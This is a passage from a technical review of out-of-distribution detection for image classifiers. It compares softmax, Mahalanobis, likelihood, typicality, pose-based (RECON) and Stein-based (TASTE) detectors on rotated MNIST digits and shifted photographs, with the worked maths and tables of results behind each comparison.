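Error rates in Daxberger and colleagues' tests fell again after 105 degrees of rotation. Digit symmetry can explain most of this drop, as it can the recovery in Kompa and colleagues' lists after about 120 degrees. The 0s, 1s and 8s make up 31% of the MNIST test set, and the 2s and 5s another 19%. If the plain network read all the upside-down 0s, 1s and 8s correctly and about two thirds of the 2s and 5s, its accuracy would be 44%, as Daxberger and colleagues report at 180 degrees. Their tables don't give results for each digit, so the actual mixture may be different.

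The 6s and 9s make up a further 20% of the test set. If the network classifies upside-down 6s as 9s and upside-down 9s as 6s, as people probably would, these digits account for 20 of the 56 percentage points of error at 180 degrees.

The studies include no human judgments or separate results for each digit, so they can't show that uncertainty rises for the digits people find strange or hard to read. The plain network's estimated confidence rises from 0.82 at 90 degrees to 0.92 at 180, which is reasonable if the increase comes from 0s and 8s but worrying if it comes from 4s.

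### How much blur could explain

Neither Ovadia and colleagues nor Daxberger and colleagues reports a control in which they rotated digits and then turned them back. Their tests do include an exact quarter turn, which adds no blur and so can partly replace that control. In Daxberger and colleagues' results, the plain network misread 84% of the digits at 90 degrees, compared with 79% at 75 degrees and 84% at 105. Its estimated confidence was slightly lower at 90 degrees than at the angles on either side. Blur therefore can't be the main cause of the errors or the loss of confidence at large angles.

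There is no such check for small angles. The subnetwork method was underconfident on upright digits, so its average confidence there was its accuracy minus its calibration error, or about 0.94. At 30 degrees, the same calculation gives about 0.79. Some of this drop may be a response to softer strokes rather than to rotation itself. The same may be true of the uncertainty in Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network, so 50 degrees may not be the angle at which such a network begins to respond to rotation.

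### Why a classifier can be confident about a sideways digit

Li and colleagues argue that these failures follow from what classifiers learn. A network learns features that separate its classes from one another, but its training doesn't require it to learn the features that would separate all of those classes from everything else.

Suppose a classifier has to separate only 1s from 7s. It could use a single feature $h$, which is 1 if the image contains a horizontal stroke and 0 if it doesn't. Let the logit for 7 exceed the logit for 1 by $10h - 5$. A real 7 and a 1 lying on its side then both get a probability of 0.993 of being a 7. The 7s' average in feature space is also at $h = 1$, so the sideways 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. An ensemble of networks that had all learned this rule would agree completely. The sideways 1 lacks the long downward stroke of a 7, but that doesn't affect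 any of these scores because the rule uses only the horizontal stroke.

LeNet has many more features than this, so most rotated digits will differ from the training digits in some of them. The example may still partly explain why the networks in the three demonstrations misclassified rotated 1s as 2s, 5s and 7s, which usually contain a horizontal stroke.

Li and colleagues tested the argument mainly on photographs. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats and their features overlapped.

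Li and colleagues also measured how well the features of four larger networks, all trained on ImageNet, could separate ID from OOD images. They gave a linear classifier the features of both kinds of image, with the correct labels. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features.

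"Irreducible" is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might detect a difference that a linear one can't. Earlier layers may also keep information that the last features lack, as they did in the mental-rotation study of large vision models. This may have helped Soni and colleagues' method, which uses activations from across the network.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may not use it effectively. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space most useful for detecting a particular OOD set, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. Similarly, choosing directions using sideways 4s could produce a detector that misses more letters.

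Another problem with softmax and energy scores is that a classifier can be uncertain about ordinary images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. A digit classifier has the same difficulty with an upright handwritten digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9. Across 14 ImageNet networks, detectors based on the logits had an average FPR95 of more than 60%.

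Advocates of failure detection could reply that they want to measure uncertainty about the label, so flagging the scrawl is a success because the classifier may well misclassify it. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help with a sideways 1 that a network classifies as a 7 with 99% confidence. A detector that relies on the softmax score would miss that error.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* tries to measure ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. It looks up the training images closest to the test image in feature space and uses their labels to estimate the class probabilities, with closer images counting for more. For two classes, the total uncertainty is

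$$U(x) = \min\{\eta, 1-\eta\} + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\tau(x), \qquad \tau^2(x) = \frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{p(x)}$$

where $\eta$ is the estimated probability of one of the classes, $p(x)$ is the density of training images around $x$, $N$ is their number and $C$ is a constant. The left-hand term of $U$ is large when the neighbours have mixed labels. The other term grows when training images are sparse.

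However, both terms contain $\eta$. If every neighbour the method uses is a 7, then $\eta$ is 0 or 1 and the total uncertainty is zero, however far away those neighbours are. The published algorithm would therefore assign no uncertainty to a sideways 1 whose neighbours are all distant 7s, unless the software smooths the estimates. The method's developers tested it on a mixture of clean digits, moderately rotated digits and pictures of house numbers. A good result on that mixture could come largely from the house numbers, so it doesn't show how well the method works at each angle.

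### Attempts to fix the problem

To improve detection, Li and colleagues put the softmax and Mahalanobis scores on the same scale and added them. The sum detected textures better for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives a sideways 1 the same features as a 7, it also gives them the same logits, so combining the scores can't distinguish them.

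Ensembles and Bayesian methods detect OOD images by measuring disagreement between plausible versions of the classifier. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement should shrink with more training data, even though OOD images remain just as unlike that data. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified ImageNet features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, the uncertainty in the layer's weights shrank and detection got worse. With enough data, the layer detected OOD images little better than an ordinary one.

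This could be why the ensembles in Daxberger and colleagues' study stayed so confident about rotated digits, since 60,000 training images are plenty for a task as easy as MNIST. But a single layer on fixed features is much simpler than a whole network. Two deep networks can agree about every upright digit and still disagree about sideways ones, and training on more upright digits wouldn't necessarily remove that disagreement. Training the same ensemble on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 digits and plotting its disagreement at each rotation angle would test the objection.

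Another approach, called outlier exposure, trains the classifier on OOD examples to give every class the same probability for them. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using a large set of other photographs as the outliers. The network became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. The office could face a similar trade-off if it used sideways digits as outliers, because the classifier might also become less confident about the 10-degree skews it has to read.

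Developers can instead add a class for inputs that fit none of the existing classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Adding an eleventh class of sideways digits to a digit classifier would probably catch other sideways digits, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a letter A.

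Larger networks with more varied training did better because they learned more features. The largest in the study was a vision transformer trained on images from across the internet. Even with its features, the linear classifier with access to the correct labels had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and actual detectors did worse.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. They say many users would rather have the classifier handle a change from handwritten to typed digits. The two aims also conflict for rotation. If the office trained its classifier on digits at every angle, the classifier would learn to give the same answer however a 4 was turned, and its outputs would contain less and less information about the angle. To flag sideways 4s as outside the declared range, the office would then need a separate program that estimates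 orientation.

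## Results for detectors based on likelihood, pose or task relevance

Experiments in 2018 showed that detectors based on a generative model's likelihood can fail badly. In principle, a model trained on upright digits should give a sideways 4 a low density and therefore a high score, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, because it learns a density over whole images. A classifier, by contrast, may learn to ignore a digit's angle.

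### Foreign images with a higher likelihood than the training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* mainly tested Glow, a reversible network that converts an image into an equally long list of latent numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a Gaussian distribution, and the image's density follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

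where $g(x)$ is the list of latent numbers, $p_z$ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much $g$ stretches the space around $x$.

The paper reports densities in bits per dimension, the number of bits a model would need to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
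|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.90 | 2.96 | MNIST digits: 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |

Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the model trained on clothes used about 880 fewer bits for the average digit than for the average piece of clothing. A detector based on that model's density would flag the clothes before the digits. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

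The explanation lies in simple pixel statistics. Suppose the training distribution $p^*$ and a foreign distribution $q$ have the same average image $x_0$. Expanding the model's log density around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ record how much the pixels vary. If $\log p$ curves downwards from $x_0$, as it does for a Gaussian, the images that vary less get the higher average density. House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. As this predicts, fading photographs towards grey raised their density, and images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

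A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. For a detector trained on digits, the riskiest inputs are therefore probably images plainer than digits, such as a blank box on a form. Rotation differs because a quarter turn moves the pixel values without changing them. Overall brightness and contrast stay the same, so a density model can respond only to where the ink is.

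### High density and typicality

Part of the problem comes from geometry in many dimensions. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, illustrate it with a Gaussian distribution. Take 784 independent numbers, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $r$ is the distance of the whole list from the origin, its log density is

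$$\log p(x) = -\frac{784}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The density is highest at the origin, where $r = 0$. But $r^2$ is a sum of 784 squares that average 1 each, so it has a mean of 784 and a standard deviation of about 40. Nearly every sample therefore lies between 26 and 30 units from the origin. The log density is 392 higher at the origin than at a distance of 28, so a detector that flags low densities would rate the origin as the most ordinary point in the space, even though samples almost never land near it.

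A typicality test flags densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low:

$$s(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - H\big|$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. In the Gaussian example, $-\log p$ has a standard deviation of about 20, so the origin's score of 392 is far outside the normal range.

An input can be strange even if its density is ordinary. An example adapted from Wang and colleagues is a vector that repeats the same two numbers 392 times, where the squares of the two numbers add up to 2. Its squared length is exactly 784, so its typicality score is essentially zero, although a random sample would never repeat itself like this. A typicality test could also miss a sideways 4 whose density happened to match that of upright digits.

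The next table gives Wang and colleagues' AUROCs for single images, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The one-sided test flags images with low density, and the two-sided test flags images whose density is far from the median. The plain Gaussian is a single bell curve fitted to the pixels.

| Model | OOD images | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep generative network | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 |
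| Deep generative network | Faces | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Deep generative network | New classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Plain Gaussian | House numbers | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Plain Gaussian | Faces | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Plain Gaussian | New classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Like the deep network, the plain Gaussian fails on house numbers, so the failure isn't specific to deep learning. The two-sided test helps with house numbers but does worse on faces. Neither test does much better than guessing in the CIFAR-100 rows. These rows are the closest to a change of meaning alone, because both datasets came from the same larger collection and the researchers removed overlapping classes.

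Wang and colleagues did better by testing what remained of each image after they subtracted an autoencoder's reconstruction. They predicted each pixel value in this remainder from earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors were correlated. For familiar images, the errors should look like random noise. This test reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the new CIFAR-100 classes. On artificial images with smaller differences in meaning, it no longer consistently outperformed the likelihood tests.

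### Density over features instead of pixels

Pixel densities also rank ordinary digits in an odd order. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, extracted densities from GANs. If the generator makes the image $x$ from a random code $z$, the density of that image is

$$p(x) = p(z)\,\big|\det J^\top J\big|^{-1/2}$$

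where $J$ contains the derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the code. The researchers labelled many generated images with their densities, then trained another network to predict the density of any image.

The most likely digits in MNIST were all simple 1s, and the least likely had many loops. The researchers then trained a new model without any 1s and tested it on all ten digits. The 1s were still the most likely. An image of a 1 is mostly black background, so its pixels are close to those of many other digits. A pixel-density detector could therefore rate held-out 1s as more familiar than the digits it was trained on. A sideways 1 is just as black, so the detector may also rate it as familiar.

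Krusinga and colleagues got more intuitive results by training the network to predict the density of the code, $p(z)$, without the determinant. The most likely digits then included a variety of shapes. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits ranked above most of the photographs by pixel density but at the bottom by code density. The photographs with the lowest code density included a car with its hood open and airplanes against a green sky, which people would probably also call unusual.

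This evidence consists of picture galleries and histograms, with no AUROCs or rotated digits. It also doesn't show that every set of features will work. According to Wang and colleagues, a typicality test on latent variables had already proved ineffective in the 2018 study.

Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong with pixel densities. Krusinga and colleagues argue that the estimates are often accurate but the true density doesn't match human intuition. Wang and colleagues found that the estimates can also be wrong. They trained two models on images from a third model whose density they could approximate. A set of artificial outliers had clearly different densities from ordinary images under the third model, but the two groups' densities overlapped heavily under one of the trained models.

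### Batches of nearly unchanged digits

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* reports near-perfect results in one test of slight rotation. Its method tests whether a batch of images came from the training distribution. The paper points out that likelihood alone can't always determine this. If the training data are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible batch is equally likely, even one in which every number is 0.5. A detector has to compare the training distribution with some alternative that fits the batch better.

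The method first uses Glow to convert the images into latent numbers. It measures certain statistics of the batch, such as which latent numbers vary together and how far they lie from the origin. For each set of statistics, it builds the maximum entropy distribution, the one that matches those statistics while assuming as little else as possible. It then compares how many bits each distribution needs to encode the batch:

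$$s(z_1,\dots,z_M) = -\log_2 P(z_1,\dots,z_M) + \log_2 \sum_i 2^{-L_i} P_i(z_1,\dots,z_M)$$

where $P$ is the distribution learned from the training data, $P_i$ is an alternative, $M$ is the number of images in the batch, and $L_i$ is the number of bits needed to describe the alternative. The score is high when an alternative encodes the batch much more briefly than $P$ does, even after paying for its own description. The charge $L_i$ stops a complicated alternative from winning by fitting chance details.

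The researchers shrank MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 8 by 8 pixels because their method has to invert large matrices. For each kind of change, they ran 500 trials with ordinary batches and 500 with altered ones. They compared their method with a typicality test that uses the batch's average log density. The table gives the AUROCs for three batch sizes.

| Change | Coding, 50 | Coding, 100 | Coding, 200 | Typicality, 50 | Typicality, 100 | Typicality, 200 |
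|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST or notMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rotation, 5° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shear, 20° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift, 2% of width and height | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Zoom, 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.502 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Zoom, 1 to 1.1 | 0.788 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
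| Zoom, 0.9 to 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Brightness, 0.2 to 2 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.788 | 0.849 | 0.911 |
| Brightness, 0.2 to 1 | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.949 | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The typicality test detects a 5-degree rotation that people would barely notice, but it misses a zoom of up to 20% in either direction. It does detect the two narrower zooms, each of which changes the digits' size in only one direction. This suggests that enlarging and shrinking digits may move their log density in opposite directions, so that the effects cancel in the batch average. The coding method also measures how the latent numbers vary, so it still detects the batch that mixes enlarged and shrunken digits.

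When digits are dimmed, the typicality test's AUROC is below 0.5 and falls further as the batch grows. The researchers attribute this to the high likelihood that altered digits can have. Darker strokes are closer to the black background, so dimming reduces the variation between pixels. But a typicality test should also flag densities that are too high. Ordinary test digits may have a slightly lower density than the training digits, as the Fashion-MNIST test images did in 2018. If so, dimming could bring a batch's average density closer to the training average than an ordinary test batch's is.

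### Resampling and batch size in the rotation result

If a stroke ends 10 pixels from the centre, rotating the digit by 5 degrees moves that end by 0.87 pixels, or about a quarter of a pixel after the image shrinks to 8 by 8. Because the movement is so small, resampling could explain much of the AUROC of 0.995. How much it explains probably depends on whether the images were rotated before or after shrinking, which the paper doesn't state. Rotating an 8 by 8 image would blur it heavily, while rotating the original and then shrinking it would average away much of the blur.

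The shifted digits provide a rough control, because a shift of 2%, about half a pixel in the original image, requires interpolation but leaves every digit at the same angle. Both methods separated these batches perfectly. Subtracting the AUROC for shifts from the AUROC for rotation gives an orientation effect of zero for the coding method and slightly below zero for typicality. The shift also changes the digits' position, so it isn't a matched control. Still, because both methods react this strongly to half a pixel of movement, their rotation results are no evidence that they respond to orientation. Batches of digits turned by 5 degrees and back would be a better comparison.

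The AUROC also describes batches of 50 digits. Suppose the scores of individual images follow a bell curve, and rotation shifts its centre without changing its width. For a two-sided test on batches of 50 to reach an AUROC of 0.995, the shift must be about 0.56 standard deviations. The same shift would give an AUROC of only about 0.65 for single digits, even if the tester knew the direction of the shift. At a threshold that accepts 95% of upright digits, the detector would flag about 14% of the rotated ones.

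According to the paper's theory, larger batches help because they let such a test detect smaller departures from the training distribution. For fixed error rates and a large batch size $M$, the smallest detectable departure, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly proportional to $1/M$. The coding method needs at least two images, so it can't score a single digit.

This sensitivity could alert the office to a slipped scanner feeder, but a detector for individual digits must not flag such a small skew.

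### Detectors trained to recognise rotations

A network can learn to recognise transformations instead of estimating a density. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) made 72 versions of every training image by combining two flips, nine shifts and four quarter-turn positions. They then trained a network to identify which version it received. The idea is that the network has to learn the usual structure of the training images to identify the version, so it will make more mistakes on unfamiliar images.

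To score a new image, the detector applies all $k$ transformations and checks whether the network can identify each one. A simple version of the score, with its sign turned, is

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(T_j(x))$$

where $T_j$ is a transformation and $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, $j$. When Golan and El-Yaniv trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as OOD, their full method had an average AUROC of 0.860. The best competing method averaged 0.648.

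Detectors that learn to tell transformed versions of an image apart have trouble with symmetric images, because some of those versions look the same. Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated this on digits. They trained a network on 8s to distinguish originals from horizontal flips, which look almost alike for an 8, then used it to detect 3s. The AUROC was 0.646. When they trained the network on 3s and used it to detect 8s, the AUROC was 0.957. Training on 8s again, but replacing the flip with a 7-pixel shift that visibly changes the image, gave 0.919.

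The same should happen with rotation. Imagine a network trained on all ten digits to recognise only the four quarter-turn positions, and suppose it does so perfectly wherever the shape allows. If it splits its probability evenly between positions that look the same, the simple score takes these values:

| Digit | Upright | Turned by 90° | Turned by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
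| 6 or 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Round 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A sideways 4 gets the highest possible score because the detector treats the image as upright, but the network, which was trained to recognise rotations, confidently classifies it as turned. An upright 6 gets 0.5 because it looks like an upside-down 9. Real 6s and 9s differ slightly, so their scores would probably be lower.

A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary digits would have to accept the upright 0s. The detector would then flag the sideways 4s, 6s, 8s and 9s and the upside-down 4s, and accept the upside-down 8s, as the office's specification requires. But it would do this because it was trained on turned digits, and the result may not extend to new characters. If the network can detect a letter A's orientation from strokes it shares with a 4, an upright A will get a score near zero and the detector will accept it.

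### Comparing a digit with its usual pose

The office could enforce a limit on the angle with a program that estimates orientation directly. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) builds one from an autoencoder that separates an image's shape from its pose. One part produces a shape code that stays the same when the image is rotated, and a decoder draws a standard version of the digit from that code. Another part estimates $\psi(x)$, the rotation that turns the standard version into the actual image. All three parts are trained together to make the rotated drawing match the original, so nobody has to label the angles.

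The training doesn't determine which way up the standard drawing is. The autoencoder might draw every 4 turned by 150 degrees, in which case an upright 4 has an estimated rotation of −150 degrees. RECON corrects this by finding the ten training images with the most similar shape codes and averaging their rotations:

$$\hat\Gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{10} d(\gamma, \psi(x_i))^2$$

where $d$ is the angular distance, measured the short way round the circle. This average is the digit's natural pose. If the training 4s leaned by up to 60 degrees either way, their estimated rotations would run from −210 to −90 degrees, with an average near −150. Subtracting the average turns the range into −60 to 60 degrees, centred on an upright 4.

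An ordinary average can fail when a digit has two common poses. If half the training forms were upside down, the average could fall at 90 degrees, where there are no digits. Urbano and colleagues therefore also offer a robust average that falls within one of the two groups.

Two further networks learn to predict the natural pose and the usual range of rotations from a new image, so the detector doesn't have to search for neighbours each time. Its score is

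$$s(x) = -\log p_{\Theta(x)}\big(\psi(x)\,\Lambda(x)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\Lambda(x)$ is the predicted natural pose, $\Theta(x)$ describes the predicted range, and $\psi(x)\,\Lambda(x)^{-1}$ is the image's rotation away from its natural pose. With an even spread of angles between −60 and 60 degrees, the score is the same everywhere inside the range and infinite outside it.

In the digit experiment, Urbano and colleagues rotated the training 0s to 4s by up to 60 degrees in either direction and the 5s to 9s by up to 90, and counted test images within the same limits as in-distribution. If test digits can have any orientation, a third of the 0s to 4s and half of the 5s to 9s are in-distribution. Correcting the arbitrary drawing angle gave consistently higher AUROCs than using the autoencoder's rotations directly. In theory the correction shouldn't matter, because subtracting a constant from every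 angle leaves the densities unchanged. Urbano and colleagues attribute the gain to easier training.

If images are labelled by angle alone, upside-down 6s and 8s count as out-of-distribution, although they look like ordinary digits. The uncorrected autoencoder drew 6s and 9s as the same standard shape. In Urbano and colleagues' examples, RECON drew both upright, which suggests that it accounts for how each digit usually appears. Reporting the AUROC separately for each digit would show how much of the error comes from symmetric shapes.

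The estimated pose can also help a classifier cope with rotation. Urbano and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the original MNIST digits was 65% accurate on rotated ones. First turning each digit to its natural pose raised accuracy to 91%, while turning it to the autoencoder's arbitrary pose lowered accuracy to 14%. The office could use the same program to straighten skewed digits and to flag those outside the declared range. It would need another detector for letters, because a letter may not have an unusual rotation.

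### Deriving a score from the classifier's sensitivity

Kozyra and Reinert aim for a score that responds only to changes that matter to a particular classifier. Their method, TASTE, combines the training density $p(x)$ with one of the classifier's outputs, $f(x)$, such as the probability of the digit it predicts:

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the output's second derivatives. The vector $\nabla \log p$ points in the direction that increases an image's probability fastest.

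The reason for this combination appears when both sides are multiplied by $p(x)$. By the product rule,

$$p(x)\,\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \nabla \cdot \big(p(x)\,\nabla f(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a divergence, which measures the net flow out of each point. Its integral over the whole space equals the flow through a boundary infinitely far away. If $p\,\nabla f$ vanishes fast enough there, that flow is zero, so

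$$\mathbb{E}_p[\mathcal{L}_p f(X)] = 0$$

This is the Stein identity. On images from the training distribution, the quantity averages zero whatever smooth function $f$ is.

Now suppose the test images come from another density, $q$. The same argument with $q$ in place of $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta f(X) + \nabla \log q(X) \cdot \nabla f(X)] = 0$$

Subtracting this zero from $\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}_p f(X)]$ cancels the Laplacians and leaves the projection formula:

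$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}_p f(X)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\nabla f(X) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right]$$

The vector $\nabla \log (q/p)$ describes the shift between the two densities. Its dot product with $\nabla f$ keeps only the part of the shift along directions that change the classifier's output, so even a large shift in other directions contributes nothing.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with a task in which a model predicts $x_2 - x_1$ from two numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. For an exact predictor, $\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. Moving the data 10 units in the direction $(1, 1)$ raises both numbers equally, so the average of $\mathcal{L}_p f$ stays at 0, while moving it 10 units in the direction $(1, -1)$ raises the average to about 14.1. Both moves lower the average log density by the same amount, so likelihood can't distinguish them. When they trained a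 small network on this task, its prediction error and the size of its TASTE score peaked in the same directions, while the log density hardly varied with direction.

For images, $\nabla \log p$ is unknown, so another network has to estimate it. Errors in the estimate can make the average differ from zero even on ordinary data. TASTE therefore subtracts the average for held-out training images:

$$r(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\tilde p} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_p[\mathcal{L}_{\tilde p} f(X)]$$

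where $\tilde p$ is the estimated density. This correction guarantees an average of zero when nothing has shifted, but it doesn't remove errors that appear only on shifted images.

The detector flags an image when $|r(x)|$ exceeds a threshold. Kozyra and Reinert define the threshold from the upper tail of $r(x)$, which ignores large negative values on ordinary images. A tester who wants a 5% false alarm rate should set it from $|r(x)|$ instead.

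### TASTE on shifted and rotated digits

Kozyra and Reinert tested TASTE with their convolutional network for padded digits, which stays accurate when digits move but not when they rotate. The TASTE score stayed near zero as the digits moved across the canvas, but it rose with the angle of rotation as the network's accuracy fell. Scores based on likelihood did not distinguish the two changes, which makes sense because the training data contained neither off-centre nor rotated digits.

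Some of the rise could be a response to blur. TASTE could help to check this, because its score is a sum with one term for each pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} + \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A map of these terms would show whether the score comes from the edges of strokes or from strokes in unexpected places.

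Kozyra and Reinert also describe the score as rising steadily with rotation, whereas other networks' accuracy recovers near 180 degrees because some digits look similar upside down. Separate curves for each digit would show whether the score for an 8 falls again when the 8 is upside down. The Stein identity concerns averages, so a clear trend across a test set doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag single images reliably.

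Confident mistakes may be harder for TASTE to detect. TASTE normally uses the probability of the predicted class as $f$. In a two-class classifier, the gradient of $f$ is $f(1-f)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. If a network reads a sideways 1 as a 7 with 99% confidence, the gradient will therefore be small unless the logits are changing very quickly. The score could then stay low, even though this is one of the most important kinds of error to flag.

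The choice of $f$ matters on photographs too. For a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet classes, Kozyra and Reinert dropped the Laplacian because estimating it took too much computation. Using the predicted class alone gave an overall AUROC of 0.722, and combining the strongest responses across classes raised it to 0.799. They report no simple way to tell whether the density estimate is accurate enough.

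Even with a perfect density estimate, TASTE would respond to shifts that affect the classifier rather than shifts that people find meaningful. A fully connected network may misclassify a 4 shifted to the edge of the canvas, and TASTE should flag it even though people see an ordinary 4. If the classifier was trained on digits at every angle, TASTE should give an upside-down 4 a low score, even if it looks odd to people.

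## Whether results on digits carry over to photographs

A photograph has colours, a background and a camera angle, and a classifier for photographs may have 1,000 classes instead of ten. Detectors could therefore behave quite differently on photographs than on small white shapes against black. Six studies help to test this because they change what a picture shows separately from how it looks, as a tester does by using letters for the first change and rotated digits for the second.

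### New classes compared with new styles

Hsu, Shen and colleagues ran an early version of the four-way comparison in *Generalized ODIN* (2020). They trained a network on photographs of 173 of the 345 object classes in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. Photographs of the other 172 classes changed only the meaning, sketches of the training classes changed only the style, and sketches of the other classes changed both.

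Their own detector, DeConf, starts from a rule of probability:

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

An ordinary classifier estimates the left-hand side, which assumes that the image is in-distribution (ID). Suppose a sideways 1 has only a 10% chance of being ID, and a 9% chance of being both ID and a 7. The classifier would then assign 90% confidence to 7. DeConf computes each logit as a ratio, $h_k(x)/g(x)$, and flags images for which every $h_k$ is low. The ratio is meant to let $h_k$ behave like the numerator above, but nothing in the training guarantees that $h_k$ and $g$ will separate this way.

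The table gives AUROCs for DeConf and three older detectors, which the researchers tuned without OOD images. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

| Test images | What changed | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Meaning | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.536 | 0.698 |
| Sketches, known classes | Style | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 0.845 |
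| Sketches, new classes | Both | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.604 | 0.891 |
| Doodles, known classes | Style | 0.788 | 0.964 | 0.674 | 0.969 |
| Doodles, new classes | Both | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.661 | 0.974 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes are harder to detect than new styles. The difference is tiny for softmax but large for DeConf, whose AUROC is 0.698 on photographs of new classes, 0.845 on sketches of known classes, and 0.891 on sketches of new classes.

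DeConf did much better than softmax on the usual kind of test, raising the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.959 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD set. But it did worse than softmax on new classes in a familiar style. A tester could reasonably have expected this from the digit results, where detectors scored 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST and much lower on generated near-OOD digits.

The experiment's weakness is that nobody matched the sizes of the two changes. A doodle looks very different from a photograph, while some of the new classes may look much like known ones. A network trained only on photographs also probably misclassifies many doodles, so an engineer who wants to catch errors would want the detector to flag them.

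Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on new classes without also changing the style of the images. They took its pictures from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, so both sets were collected the same way. They removed every class broader or narrower than a standard one. They also removed all living things, because the label hierarchy is inconsistent for them. Look-alikes such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins, were removed too. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and 6 hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

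They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows AUROCs for five of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an OOD set from a different source. ASH-B discards much of a network's activity before computing a score.

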